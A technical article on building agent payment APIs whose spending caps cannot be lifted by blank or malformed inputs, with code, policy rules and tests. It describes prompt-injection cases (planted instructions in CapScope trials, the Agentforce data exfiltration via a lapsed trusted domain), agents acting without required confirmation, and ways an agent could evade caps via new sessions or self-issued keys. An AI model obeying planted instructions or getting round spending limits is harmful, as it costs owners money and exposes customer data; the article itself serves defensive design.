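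OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, groups problems more broadly. Its 2025 list for web applications includes a category for mishandled exceptional conditions, which covers failing open. Its 2023 list for APIs starts with broken object level authorisation, the flaw in both the gym's system and grackle's. Neither list has a separate category for limits that a blank input removes.

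OWASP's 2026 list for applications built on language models includes "unbounded consumption", where an application doesn't properly control the resources it uses. SC Media reports that this risk has risen from tenth place to sixth since the 2025 list. The missing limits in cardano402 fit this category fairly well.

SC Media also describes a simulation of this risk by the security company Forcepoint. A research agent read a source designed to keep suggesting new topics. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of 10 dollars, and stopped only because the researchers had capped the demonstration. With a call budget and an automatic stop, it made one call and spent 2 cents. Forcepoint had not seen this kind of attack outside a simulation. OWASP's example of the wider risk is a long conversation in which the cost of each turn rises from about a tenth of a cent to 50 cents.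 Each request is within its limit while the total keeps growing, much as each of Citigroup's remaining orders was below 2 billion dollars.

### Whether an agent's blank value has lifted a cap

No public case is known in which a blank or malformed value from an agent lifted a spending cap. The known cases each contain only part of that sequence. In PowerLine, a blank value disabled a check, but an operator rather than an agent had left it blank. Contentful's tools let a model's value override a setting, but the setting was an address, not a spending cap. In the gym and PocketOS incidents, agents did real damage, but with well-formed requests that the APIs were built to accept. The advisories for cardano402, mpp and grackle describe what could happen and report no losses.

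Such cases may be rare. The blank-cap failure requires three separate errors in the API, and many products keep their caps in the account's settings rather than in the payment request. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, models also tended to make up a missing value rather than leave it blank.

But the lack of a public case is weak evidence, because these failures are hard to see and nobody is obliged to report most of them. Vulnerability databases cover published software, so a firm's in-house payment API would not normally appear in them. If the firm's own logs record the limit after conversion, they show a `cap` of 0, with no sign that the agent sent an empty string. The payment would look like any other payment to a supplier. A thorough search of bug trackers and company incident reports might therefore find a case that the affected firm recorded as a different kind of failure.

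The public knows about the price of −1 on Citigroup's screen because the order moved share prices across Europe and a regulator investigated. A small firm that lost 4,000 dollars to a blank `cap` would more likely ask the supplier for a refund and fix the code than publicize the loss.

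## Designing and testing limits that bad input cannot lift

The faulty payment API paid a 4,000-dollar invoice because the agent left `cap` blank. The errors were in these two lines:

```javascript
if ("cap" in request) limit = Number(request.cap);    // "" becomes 0
if (limit !== 0 && request.amount > limit) return refuse();
```

A developer who fixes the code to handle blank inputs could still miss a zero or the word "fifty". It is safer to rebuild the code so that it pays only after confirming that every condition for payment is met, and stops at anything it doesn't recognise.

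### Reading the request once

The rebuilt API starts by turning the request into typed values, whose type and range the program has already checked:

```javascript
const isCents = n => Number.isSafeInteger(n) && n >= 0;

function parsePayment(body) {
  const { payee, amount_cents, cap_cents, ...unknown } = body;

  if (Object.keys(unknown).length > 0) reject("unknown field");
  if (typeof payee !== "string" || payee.trim() === "") reject("payee");
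  if (!isCents(amount_cents) || amount_cents === 0) reject("amount_cents");
  if ("cap_cents" in body && !isCents(cap_cents)) reject("cap_cents");

  return { payee, amount: amount_cents, cap: cap_cents };
}
```

`reject` raises an error, so the request ends before any money moves. The messages here are short, but real ones should identify the rule the agent broke.

`Number.isSafeInteger` returns true only for whole numbers that JavaScript can store exactly, and false for text, null, lists, fractions, NaN and infinity. It doesn't convert its input, so a blank no longer becomes 0, and the check also rejects limits such as "fifty" and `1e999`. The test for negative numbers stops a credit note from lowering the day's total. The test for unknown fields catches a limit that the agent has misspelled as `Cap`, which the old code ignored.

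Storing money as whole cents removes the ambiguity in a value like "1.050", which could mean about one dollar or about a thousand. The field also needs a new name, because an old client that sent 40 in `amount` for a 40-dollar invoice would otherwise pay 40 cents. With the field renamed `amount_cents`, the old client gets an unknown-field error instead.

After this point, the program uses only the values that `parsePayment` returned. In the earlier unit error, the code checked one version of the amount and paid another. That can't happen if `body` goes no further than this function and `pay` also takes cents.

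PAIML's *Schema-Driven Validation*, a guide to writing MCP servers in Rust, contrasts two ways to read an optional limit. The version it warns against uses a default of 100 whenever it can't read the limit, so the agent never finds out about its mistake. The recommended version uses the default only if the field is missing, and returns an error for null, text or anything else that isn't a whole number.

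Rejecting null creates a problem for agents whose schema has to list every field as required, because they can't leave out `cap_cents`. The developer can offer them two tools, one with no cap field and one that requires it, so the agent never needs a placeholder for a missing value.

### A cap that a request can only lower

The owner's stored cap now has a mode, and an amount if the mode is "limited". These are the two valid forms:

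```json
{"mode": "limited", "cents": 5000}
{"mode": "unlimited"}
```

An owner who wants no limit has to select that option by name, and 0 means the agent may spend nothing. Waxell's *Spawn Limit Policy* shows how awkward it is to treat 0 as no limit. The policy limits how many other agents an agent can start, but a limit of 0 or less allows any number. To block them all, the documentation advises setting the limit to 1 and relying on the first request to breach it.

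The API then works out the effective cap:

```javascript
function effectiveCap(stored, requested) {
  if (stored.mode === "unlimited") return requested ?? "unlimited";

  if (stored.mode === "limited" && isCents(stored.cents)) {
    return Math.min(stored.cents, requested ?? stored.cents);
  }
  throw new Error("This account has no valid cap.");
}
```

The lower of the request's cap and the owner's cap now applies, so a request can lower the limit but not raise it. The old code let the request's cap replace the owner's. `Math.min` is safe here because both arguments have already passed `isCents` and a cap of 0 now means zero cents. It was unreliable earlier because it could receive NaN, or a 0 that meant "unlimited".

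| Stored cap | No requested cap | $30 requested | $500 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $30 | $50 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| unlimited | unlimited | $30 | $500 |
| missing, null or blank | error | error | error |

Developers tend to leave out the last row. If a database change wipes the owner's setting, the API stops paying until somebody restores that setting.

Using the word "unlimited" to represent no limit has a small extra benefit in JavaScript. If a programmer forgets to handle that value and writes only `amount <= limit`, the comparison is false because "unlimited" can't be converted to a number, so the API rejects the payment.

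### Spending the daily allowance only once

Suppose the firm has spent 160 dollars of its 200-dollar daily limit when the stationery agent and the travel agent each request a 40-dollar payment. If the API reads the total for both requests before it updates the total for either, it approves both payments, and the firm's spending for the day reaches 240 dollars.

The repair is to make the check and the update a single operation in the database:

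```sql
UPDATE daily_totals
SET    spent_cents = spent_cents + 4000
WHERE  account_id = 17
  AND  day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND  spent_cents + 4000 <= daily_cap_cents;
```

The database makes the second update wait for the first, then checks it against the new total. One update changes a row and the other changes none. The API pays only if exactly one row changed. If the row is missing or the cap is NULL, no row changes, so the API refuses to pay.

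The same mistake can occur in a policy language. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in which three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive before any has settled, under a cap of 5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers finds none and allows all three, while a rule that differs by one word and adds up requests refuses the third. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for API access, calculates the day's spending from settled payments or used payment tokens. Such a total also misses payments still in progress unless the system handles requests one at a time.

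A system that counts money before it moves must also decide what to do if the payment fails. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents and limits their resources, distinguishes a preliminary check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which records the most the call could use before the call goes out. The system releases the reservation if it is certain that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement, it counts the full reservation as used. Under this rule, the payment API would deduct 40 dollars from the day's allowance when the bank doesn't answer, even though the payment may not have gone through. Releasing the money instead would risk spending it twice.

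Reservations also help when nobody knows the cost in advance, as with calls to a language model. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, proposes reserving an upper estimate of each call's cost and refusing to send the call if the budget can't cover it. This guarantees that spending stays within the budget only if the estimate is high enough and the provider reports its charges truthfully. Invoices are easier to handle because the amount is fixed before payment.

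### Both invoices in the old and new code

The complete payment function is short:

```javascript
async function handlePayment(account, body) {
  const { payee, amount, cap } = parsePayment(body);
  const limit = effectiveCap(account.paymentCap, cap);
  const withinCap = limit === "unlimited" || amount <= limit;

  if (withinCap && (await reserveToday(account, amount)) === true) {
    return pay(payee, amount);        // pay() takes cents
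  }
  return refuse("The payment exceeds a limit.");
}
```

`reserveToday` runs the database update and returns true if one row changed. The comparison with `true` guards against a common mistake, forgetting `await`. Without `await`, the call returns a placeholder for the database's answer. The placeholder counts as true in a condition but doesn't equal `true`, so the API refuses.

The table shows both invoices with each cap value the agent might send. It leaves out the daily cap, which would stop the larger invoice anyway. The new API receives ordinary numbers in cents, so 30 dollars arrives as 3000.

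| Requested cap | $40, old code | $40, new code | $4,000, old code | $4,000, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no field | pays | pays | refuses | refuses |
| 30 dollars | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 5,000 dollars | pays | pays | pays | refuses |
| 0 | pays | refuses | pays | refuses |
| `""` or `" "` | pays | error | pays | error |
| `null` | pays | error | pays | error |
| `[]` | pays | error | pays | error |
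| `"fifty"` | pays | error | pays | error |
| `1e999` | pays | error | pays | error |
| −1 | refuses | error | refuses | error |
| 50 dollars in quotation marks | pays | error | refuses | error |
| 30 dollars, field misspelled `Cap` | pays | error | refuses | error |

The new code never pays the larger invoice. It also fails to pay the smaller one in several rows where the call was probably not malicious, including the row with quotation marks. The agent then has to correct its call and try again.

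Bad amounts produce errors too. The old code would have passed a missing amount, null, "forty", "4,000" and −4,000 to `pay`, because none of them compares as greater than 50 in JavaScript. One unit error is still possible. If the agent means 40 dollars but sends 40 in `amount_cents`, the API pays the stationer 40 cents, which is too little but within the limit.

### A separate key for changing limits

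None of this helps if the agent's key can change the stored cap. The key should let the agent make payments and read the limits. Changing a cap, or doing anything with the same effect, such as switching the mode to "unlimited", should require the owner's credential. It is easy to overlook the power to create new keys. If the agent can issue itself a key with the owner's permissions, it can use that key to change the cap.

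The API should also identify the account from the key, never from a field in the request. Otherwise an agent could name another account with a higher cap.

The operation that changes settings needs the same strict parsing. An update that omits the cap doesn't change it, and one that sets it to null gets an error. Only an explicit `{"mode": "unlimited"}` removes the cap.

If the 4,000-dollar invoice turns out to be genuine, the owner could approve one payment of 4,000 dollars to one payee, valid for an hour, and leave the 50-dollar cap as it was. This is safer than raising the cap to 5,000 dollars for the payment, because people forget to lower it afterward. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, suggests giving agents narrow permissions of this kind that last for a single action. The approval has to apply to the daily cap as well, or that cap will block the payment.

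### Policy engines

An organisation with many tools may prefer to keep its limits in one place. Before forwarding a call, a gateway can consult a policy engine, a program that decides whether to allow a request by comparing it with written rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the company's service for agents has offered this since March, including rules for validating inputs, and security staff can change the rules without changing the agent's code.

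The rules have to handle malformed values as carefully as the API does. AWS's service uses Cedar, an open-source policy language. Here are two ways to write the 50-dollar cap in it:

```text
// Version A
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource)
when { context.amount_cents > 5000 };

// Version B
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource)
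when { context.amount_cents > 0 && context.amount_cents <= 5000 };
```

According to its documentation, Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. Comparing text with a number causes an error, as does reading a field that doesn't exist.

Most people would state the cap as in version A, which fails open. If the amount arrives as the text "400000", the engine skips the rule that forbids large payments but still applies the rule that permits payments, so it allows the call. In version B, the engine skips the only rule and denies the call.

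Cedar's designers considered denying every request that caused an error in any rule, but decided against it because adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones could suddenly make it refuse everything. That choice is reasonable for a general-purpose language, but it gives the person writing a cap more to remember. Version B also has a weakness, since a broader rule elsewhere that permits all payments would override the cap.

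One Cloud Please, a site about cloud computing, describes a forbidding rule that still works when a field is missing, because it forbids the request unless the field exists and has an acceptable value. For the cap, this rule would block a request with no amount, but an amount sent as text would still cause an error and disable the rule. The site also suggests that the application could refuse any request for which the engine reports an error, even if the engine's decision is "allow", which covers both cases.

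Enforcing a limit on a total requires data from earlier requests. AWS's Dogwood extends Cedar with rules that can refer to an agent's earlier actions, for example to compute a running total over the past hour. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the gateway groups calls into sessions and that each rule can only use the history of its own session. If an engine has a rule that uses this history, a request with an empty session identifier fails with a validation error, as a request with a blank value should.

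The caller supplies the session identifier, and each new session starts with an empty history. An agent that controls its own identifier could therefore spend up to the limit, then do so again in a new session. AWS warns about this in its security notes. Changing the rules also ends open sessions, and the sessions that replace them start with empty histories. A session-based rule can therefore limit spending on a single task, but the firm's daily cap of 200 dollars needs a total kept for the whole account.

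Ordinary rate limits are a poor substitute for such a total. Microsoft warns users of its API gateway that rate limiting is "never completely accurate", because the counting is spread across several machines. A few extra calls rarely matter when the limit protects a server from overload, but they do matter when each call makes a payment.

### Ceilings that an agent's own policy cannot raise

The rule that a request can only tighten the cap also works for whole policies. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the owner of the data writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. A second policy, for a particular agent, can only narrow the first. A proxy handles every call the agent makes and every response it receives. The paper calls this out-of-band policy enforcement because it takes place outside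 the agent's reasoning. Redpanda Data, the software company where Millstone, Akidau and colleagues work, uses a version of the scheme in production.

The proxy combines the two by taking the more restrictive result at each point. If a caller asks for n records and the agent's policy allows 100, the proxy requests min(n, 100). It keeps only the fields that both policies allow and joins their filters with "and". Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the order of the rules doesn't matter and an added restriction can't widen access. Two of those conditions are that the proxy never fills in a default value on a write, and that it may leave a field out only if the service then keeps the stored value. A blank cap that a service treats as "remove the limit" would break the second condition.

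The definition of any limit the proxy adjusts also has to specify which direction is stricter, because a spending cap gets stricter as it falls, but a minimum like the one mpp lacked gets stricter as it rises.

The researchers tested the design on 71 tasks with simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They ran each task three times with each of 17 combinations of model and safeguard, using four models in all, for 3,621 trials. They mainly compared agents given six data-handling rules in their prompt with agents given the same rules plus the proxy.

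| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data exposed, or a forbidden change made | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change made | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task done | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done with no violation | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The last two rows depend on another model's judgment. When the researchers gave each family of related tasks equal weight, the reduction in exposures and forbidden changes was still large, at 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

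The fall in completed tasks is harder to interpret. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy should refuse or hold for approval, and agents behind the proxy completed none of those. Only five tasks called for requests the proxy should pass unchanged. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

The study supports keeping enforcement outside the model, but its main weakness for the payment API is that it did not test a cap on an amount or a daily total. The released program contains code that lowers a number in a request to an allowed maximum, but neither simulated system's schema could trigger that code. Rules about running totals existed only as a design.

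The tests also showed, by accident, that the software behind a proxy can undo its restrictions. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated service could not properly process the filter that the proxy had built, and in 65 of them it applied a broader one, even though the proxy had narrowed the request correctly. The results barely changed when the researchers excluded those trials. But a gateway that lowers a cap also depends on the API behind it, which is a good reason to run the final check against the cap in the system that moves the money.

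### Capabilities and divided budgets

CapScope, the scheme by Bouras and colleagues that blocked most planted instructions, is meant for coding agents that delegate work and gives each one its own set of permissions, or capabilities. Before the main agent reads any file, a separate model call predicts which permissions the task will need, using only the user's request and the file names. The harness then freezes this set. When the main agent hands a subtask to another agent, it can pass on part of the set but can't add to it. For example, an agent that runs tests gets no permission to edit code, even if the overall task requires edits.

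That division accounted for most of CapScope's advantage. The best alternative, a policy tailored to each task but shared by all its agents, let through 33 planted actions, compared with 3 for CapScope. A fixed list of forbidden commands was almost useless because the planted actions looked like normal work. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, and the alternatives completed 68 to 72. In two of CapScope's seven failures, the initial prediction had left out a permission the repair needed.

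The payment API could divide its allowance the same way, with 120 dollars a day for the stationery agent and 80 for the travel agent. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that does this for agents' budgets. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's. An agent with a limited budget can't give another agent an unlimited one.

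An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, even though the library was written to enforce budgets. A parent agent with 200 dollars could hand over −100 dollars and end up with 300. A table of boundary cases would have included a negative amount. The same version also ignored a dollar budget that had run out. The next release fixed both errors.

Concordat also withholds tools until the agent may use them. Sikaroudi tested this on 50 customer-service tasks for an airline whose policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change. Simulated customers were told to resist the first request for confirmation. An ordinary agent made changes without a yes in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1, and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. With Concordat there were no such violations, but this was certain in advance because the test used the same definition of "yes" as the library. The ordinary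 agent's results are informative because they show how often an agent broke a rule in its prompt when a customer resisted.

### Testing the cap

The simplest tests use values on either side of each boundary. For a stored cap of 50 dollars and no spending so far that day, the table might be:

| `amount_cents` | Expected result |
|---|---|
| −1 or 0 | error |
| 1 | pays |
| 4999 or 5000 | pays |
| 5001 | refuses |
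| 9007199254740992 | error, too large to store exactly |

The daily cap needs its own pair. With 150 dollars already spent, a payment of 50 should succeed. With 150.01 spent, it should fail.

Developers often test only the upper boundary. In PAIML's example, the schema requires a limit from 1 to 10,000, but the accompanying validation function checks only whether the limit is above 10,000, so a limit of 0 passes. If the server relied on that function alone, it would not enforce the schema's minimum.

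A table covers only values that somebody thought of. In a property-based test, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates hundreds of inputs to try to break it. The most important rule for the payment API is that no request raises the effective cap. This test uses fast-check, a JavaScript library:

```javascript
fc.assert(fc.property(fc.jsonValue(), cap => {
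  const body = {
    payee: "Hill Stationery",
    amount_cents: 5001,
    cap_cents: cap
  };
  return !wouldPay(account, body);
}));
```

`wouldPay` runs the checks without moving any money, and treats an error as a refusal. The library fills `cap_cents` with random values, including numbers, text, lists and nulls. If any of them raises the cap by even one cent, `wouldPay` approves the $50.01 payment and the test fails.

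When several limits overlap, each test should use an amount that only the limit being tested would block. A test with 4,000 dollars would pass even if the cap on single payments were broken, because the daily cap would block the payment.

An API that refuses everything would also pass this test, so the developer needs to test that valid payments succeed. Any payment from 1 cent to 50 dollars should go through if the request sets no cap and enough allowance is left.

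Millstone and colleagues used property-based tests to check that an agent's policy never exceeded the owner's. They then checked the tests by introducing faults on purpose, a method called mutation testing. The tests caught all 23 faults that changed the program's behaviour. For the payment API, a developer might replace `Math.min` with `Math.max` or delete the check for unknown fields, and if no test fails, the tests are too weak.

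Some bad input exists only in the raw text of a request. A generator of ordinary JSON values won't produce a repeated `amount_cents` field, a missing bracket or perhaps even `1e999`. Fuzzing covers these by sending the API large numbers of damaged or random messages. The developer doesn't have to predict the right error for each message, only check afterwards that the ledger contains no payment above the cap.

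If the API is behind a gateway, the fuzzer should send its messages through the gateway, since the two may parse the same text differently. The gateway can avoid most such differences by rejecting bad values and then building a new request from the values it parsed.

Parallel calls need a separate test. If the developer sends 100 payments of 40 dollars at once under a daily cap of 200 dollars, exactly five should succeed. Sending the payments one after another would never reveal an error that lets two agents spend the same allowance.

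Tests that check only the final result can miss a broken rule. In one of Sikaroudi's runs, the ordinary agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, but 8 of them received full marks on the benchmark because the customer's booking ended up as expected. Similarly, if a payment check ignores a blank cap and an agent pays a genuine 40-dollar invoice, the payment looks right. Only a record of the effective cap would show that no limit applied.

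### Logging the effective cap

Each payment should therefore leave a record of the limit that applied to it and where the limit came from:

```json
{
  "cap_received": "field missing",
  "cap_stored": 5000,
  "cap_effective": 5000,
  "amount": 4000,
  "spent_before": 16000,
  "decision": "paid"
}
```

The first field holds what the agent sent, before any parsing, so the owner can tell a missing cap from a blank or a null. The API should write a similar record for calls it rejects. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* recommends logging every blocked input and looking for patterns. A sudden rise in blank caps could mean somebody has changed the model or the schema.

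The owner can also search the records for payments that should not exist. In PostgreSQL, the obvious query for amounts above the cap would miss any payment whose cap is NULL. This one includes them:

```sql
SELECT * FROM payments
WHERE (amount_cents <= cap_effective) IS NOT TRUE;
```

If the API stores no number for unlimited accounts, the query lists their payments too, which is a useful reminder that those accounts exist.

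A limit can also be missing because nobody switched it on. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that controls a company's spending on AI models. Its spending rules are enabled by default because a cap that somebody forgot to enable would silently do nothing. A separate setting determines whether an enabled rule can block calls, so an operator still has to check both settings.

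### What strict limits cost

Stricter parsing rejects more calls, and agents don't always recover. In Sikaroudi's tests with Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent under Concordat completed 105 of 128 runs, against 112 for the ordinary agent, a difference small enough to be chance. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the ordinary agent completed, it had broken the rule, while the Concordat agent had passed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. In a later test with GPT-4.1, with three sentences added to the instructions telling the agent to ask again, the Concordat agent did slightly better than the ordinary one. Because both the model and the instructions had changed, the cause is uncertain.

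An agent needs an error message stating that `cap_cents` must be a whole number, but a message that includes the exact cap also shows a misled agent how much it can still take. Millstone and colleagues return only a general failure when policy denies a call. For the payment API, it seems sensible to explain malformed input in full but give little detail when refusing a request over the limit. An agent could still find the cap by trying different amounts, and the owner may want to give an honest agent the cap anyway.

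Old clients take the most work for an established service. They send `amount` in dollars, some send numbers in quotation marks, and their developers may no longer maintain them. The API's owner can run the old and new operations side by side for a while, but the old one has to apply the stored cap from the first day. Otherwise an agent could avoid the cap by calling the old operation.

Stored settings also need migrating. If an account's cap is 0 under the old rules, the owner may have meant "unlimited" or "block everything", and no program can determine which. The safest course is to ask the owner and apply a low cap until they reply, although some legitimate payments will fail in the meantime.

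A trial period makes these problems easier to measure. AWS lets customers log a policy's decisions without enforcing them. The payment API's owner could run the new parsing this way for two weeks and contact the developers whose calls would have failed. The stored cap should stay in force throughout, and someone has to remember to end the trial.

The checks add little delay to a payment. The API makes a few comparisons and one database update, while the agent may spend several seconds writing its next call. Larger systems can be slower. InfoQ reports that a Dogwood rule can take longer to evaluate as the event history grows, and that Cedar's formal analysis tools can't check rules of this kind.

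Runs under CapScope took 316 seconds on average, more than twice the 145 seconds without a policy. Five runs that reached the 15-minute limit account for part of this, and the median was 208 seconds. Setting up each agent's permissions may also have taken time, but much of the delay probably came from agents retrying refused actions. The model attempted the planted action in 34 runs under CapScope and tried more than once in 27 of them, where a person watching could have stopped it after the first refusal.

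Even the repaired API will pay a fraudster if the amounts are within the caps. A list of approved payees would stop most of these payments, but such lists go out of date. O'Reilly describes a 2025 flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents. Instructions hidden in a web form could make an agent send customer data to an outside domain. The domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations after its registration had lapsed, and the researchers who found the flaw bought it for about five dollars.
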